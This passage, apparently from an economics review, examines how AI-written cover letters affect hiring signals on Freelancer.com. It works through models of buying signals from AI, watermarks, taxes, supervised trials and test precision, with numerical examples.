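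These results may differ from the simulated 5 per cent fall in pay because the simulation removes letters completely, whereas the tool wrote only 17 per cent of them in its first five months. A fall of less than one percentage point in the share of jobs filled would also be hard to see on a chart. Cui and colleagues suggest that work histories partly replaced letters. If Galdin and Silbert are right that reputation is a poor guide to the ability that letters revealed, employers may have kept hiring at the same rate but chosen less well. Neither study directly measures the ability of the people hired after the change. The closest evidence is the completion rate, which hardly changed in either study.

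Relying on reputation makes it harder for newcomers to get started. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, employers hire workers with no previous jobs 7 per cent less often and those with the best reputations 2 per cent more often. First-time job seekers elsewhere may have no work history, so employers would have less to judge them by in place of the letter.

Other experiments give mixed results. Cui and colleagues cite Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), who found that generative AI can make screening less accurate. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a field experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which job seekers given writing assistance were hired more often and at higher wages, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. The software mainly corrected spelling and grammar, which can make a worker's real experience easier to see. Software that writes the whole cover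 letter can instead hide how little the applicant has thought about the job.

Employers may still be able to detect some effort. More than three-quarters of the letters written with the tool were sent within a minute, but a worker was more likely to get the job when she spent longer on the letter. An extra 3.2 minutes was associated with a rise of 0.29 percentage points in her chance of being hired, compared with an average success rate of 0.44 per cent. This may be because workers take more care over jobs that suit them, or because employers notice careful editing that scores based on the job description don't measure.

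### When workers can buy the signal by the unit

A signal can remain informative even when AI is cheap. In *AI and the Market for Signals*, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) study workers who can buy output from an AI industry at a price per unit and submit it as their own. Employers see only each worker's total output. The lowest types buy output and the highest types buy none, yet there is an equilibrium in which employers still learn every worker's type.

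The earlier example with continuous types shows how this can happen. A worker of type θ produces θ, and a signal of size a costs her a/θ. Without AI, she chooses a signal of θ²/2. Now suppose anyone can buy units of the signal for 0.5 each, which is cheaper for types below 2 than producing their own. A buyer who pretends to be one unit better raises her wage by 1, so the extra signal must cost her 1 to deter her. That takes two units at 0.5 each. Signals therefore rise by two units for each unit of type up to type 2, above which workers prefer to produce their own.

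| Type | Signal without AI | Payoff without AI | Signal with AI | Payoff with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2, bought | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 3, bought | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.5, own work | 0.83 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 10, own work | 1.5 |

Everyone earns the same wage as before, because employers still identify every type, but everyone is worse off. Buyers spend their whole wage on the signal. Types 3 and 4 buy nothing, but they have to produce two more units to stay ahead of the buyers. Here a lower signal cost makes the best workers send more of the signal, whereas in the countersignalling example with good grades, a higher cost led more people to send it.

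In the example, separation among the buyers is fragile. Every signal up to type 2's gives a buyer a payoff of zero, so she does not strictly prefer the one meant for her type. The same problem arose when education cost both of Spence's types the same. Cetemen and Ozdenoren argue that a small difference in how well types use AI is enough to select the separating equilibrium, but they also find equilibria in which the lowest types pool. Cover letters can therefore fail to distinguish the weakest workers from one another while the best workers still stand out.

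In the full model, effort becomes more burdensome as a worker does more of it, so middle types do some of the work and buy the rest from AI. Effort also builds skills, so if AI is cheap enough that the lowest types do no work, they learn nothing. As in the table, no worker gains in the separating equilibrium if the output is worthless in itself, as with a student's exercises. If the output is valuable and AI is cheap enough, everyone gains.

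The results change again if workers can also sell their own output. Once AI output is abundant, its price equals its market value. A worker can then sell what she makes and buy what she submits, so her signal no longer depends on how hard she works. She works only for the sale value and ignores the skills she would gain, so she never works more than she would if employers knew her type, and may work less.

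The model describes Freelancer.com only loosely. In the model, high types can always submit more, but there is a limit to how good a cover letter can be. Workers in the model also pay for each unit, while the website's tool came with a membership and cost nothing extra per letter. Without a price per unit, the buyers in the example would have no reason to stop, and everyone would buy. The average time spent on each application also fell, although a few able workers could still have been trying harder.

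*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) examines what happens when AI companies can charge both a membership fee and a price per unit. Suppose improving a letter by one unit by hand takes effort worth 2 to a low type and 1 to a high type. AI reduces the effort to 0.3 and 0.2, but the company charges 0.4 for membership and 0.4 per unit. The low type joins once she needs about 0.3 units, while the high type, who saves less by joining, waits until she needs a full unit. Between these levels, further improvement costs the low type 0.7 per unit in effort and fees, while the high type, still writing by hand, bears a cost of 1. Single crossing is reversed, so a small improvement no longer proves ability, and a large one may cost more than being recognized as a high type is worth. Pooling can then survive even the D1 refinement.

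### Repairing the signal

The most direct fix is to ask for evidence that AI cannot easily produce. In Vaccari's model, employers can also watch applicants work in a supervised trial of limited length, where high types have a larger cost advantage. Everyone can pool only if all applicants use the whole trial, because otherwise a high type could prove herself by doing a little more. A longer trial usually makes pooling harder, but it can also lead a monopoly AI provider to switch from helping high types separate to helping low types pool with them, which leaves employers with less information.

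Banning AI also has a drawback. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites research showing that after the programming website Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers, answers became longer and showed more expertise, but fewer people took part.

Reading applications more cleverly is less promising. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) shows that as applicants differ more in their ability to manipulate their reports, the benefit employers get from using those reports shrinks towards zero, however complicated the rule they use.

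A tax on AI output would raise the price of imitation. In the example above, raising the price from 0.5 to 1 would increase type 3's payoff from 0.83 to 1.33. Reliable watermarks that let employers ignore purchased output would return everyone to the payoffs without AI. But Cetemen and Ozdenoren find that both policies can do harm when the output is useful, because they also discourage its production. Taxes can also make people who already work too hard work even harder. Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that, under natural assumptions, someone with limited computing power can remove any strong watermark without spoiling the output.

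Employers could instead replace the letter with something they can score exactly, such as a coding test. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) shows that more exact scoring can make employers worse at choosing applicants. In the model, the employer sees an applicant's effort with random error, then accepts or rejects her. An applicant of type θ who makes effort e gets a payoff of 1 − e/θ if accepted and −e/θ if rejected.

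Suppose types are spread evenly between 1 and 3, and accepting type θ is worth θ − 2.5 to the employer, so she wants to accept only types above 2.5. The next table applies the model with errors that follow a double exponential distribution, which the model allows.

| Standard deviation of the error | Weakest type who makes an effort | Employer's gain, as a share of the gain from knowing every type |
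|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 2.57 | 65% |
| 0.64 | 2.47 | 68% |
| 0.47 | 2.18 | 47% |
| 0.28 | 2.06 | 24% |
| Almost zero | 2.06 | 22% |

At first, a more accurate test helps the employer make fewer mistakes. But it also makes effort less risky, so weaker applicants start preparing for the test. Once the test is quite accurate, few mistakes remain, and greater precision mainly brings in applicants the employer would rather reject. Applicants as a group do better, since more of them pass.

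The employer could avoid this by committing to a high standard. If the test were almost exact and the pass mark were 2.5, the effort of passing would outweigh the value of acceptance for anyone below type 2.5. Everyone who tried would then be worth accepting, so the employer would also want to take someone who fell just short. Applicants expect this, so the standard falls to about 2.06. Si and Zhou prove that if the employer can commit in advance, greater precision always helps her. A fixed, published pass mark may therefore be as important as a better test.

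Employers might also give up on signals and examine every applicant themselves. *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks* (He, 2025) argues that receivers may do this for a reason unrelated to the applicants, so separation collapses from the receiver's side. Suppose an employer is unsure how well her current worker suits her and can find out only by comparing him with someone else. If her uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2, examining an applicant she expects to be worse than him by 1 is worth at least 0.40 to her, and examining one she expects to be worse by 2 is worth at least 0.17. If an examination costs 0.1, she examines both, so a costly signal does nothing to get the better applicant noticed. The result depends on the assumption that she can learn about her own worker only through comparison. It also does not seem to describe Freelancer.com, where Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers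 considered about 12 of an average of 29 applications per job before ChatGPT, and 17 of 63 afterwards.
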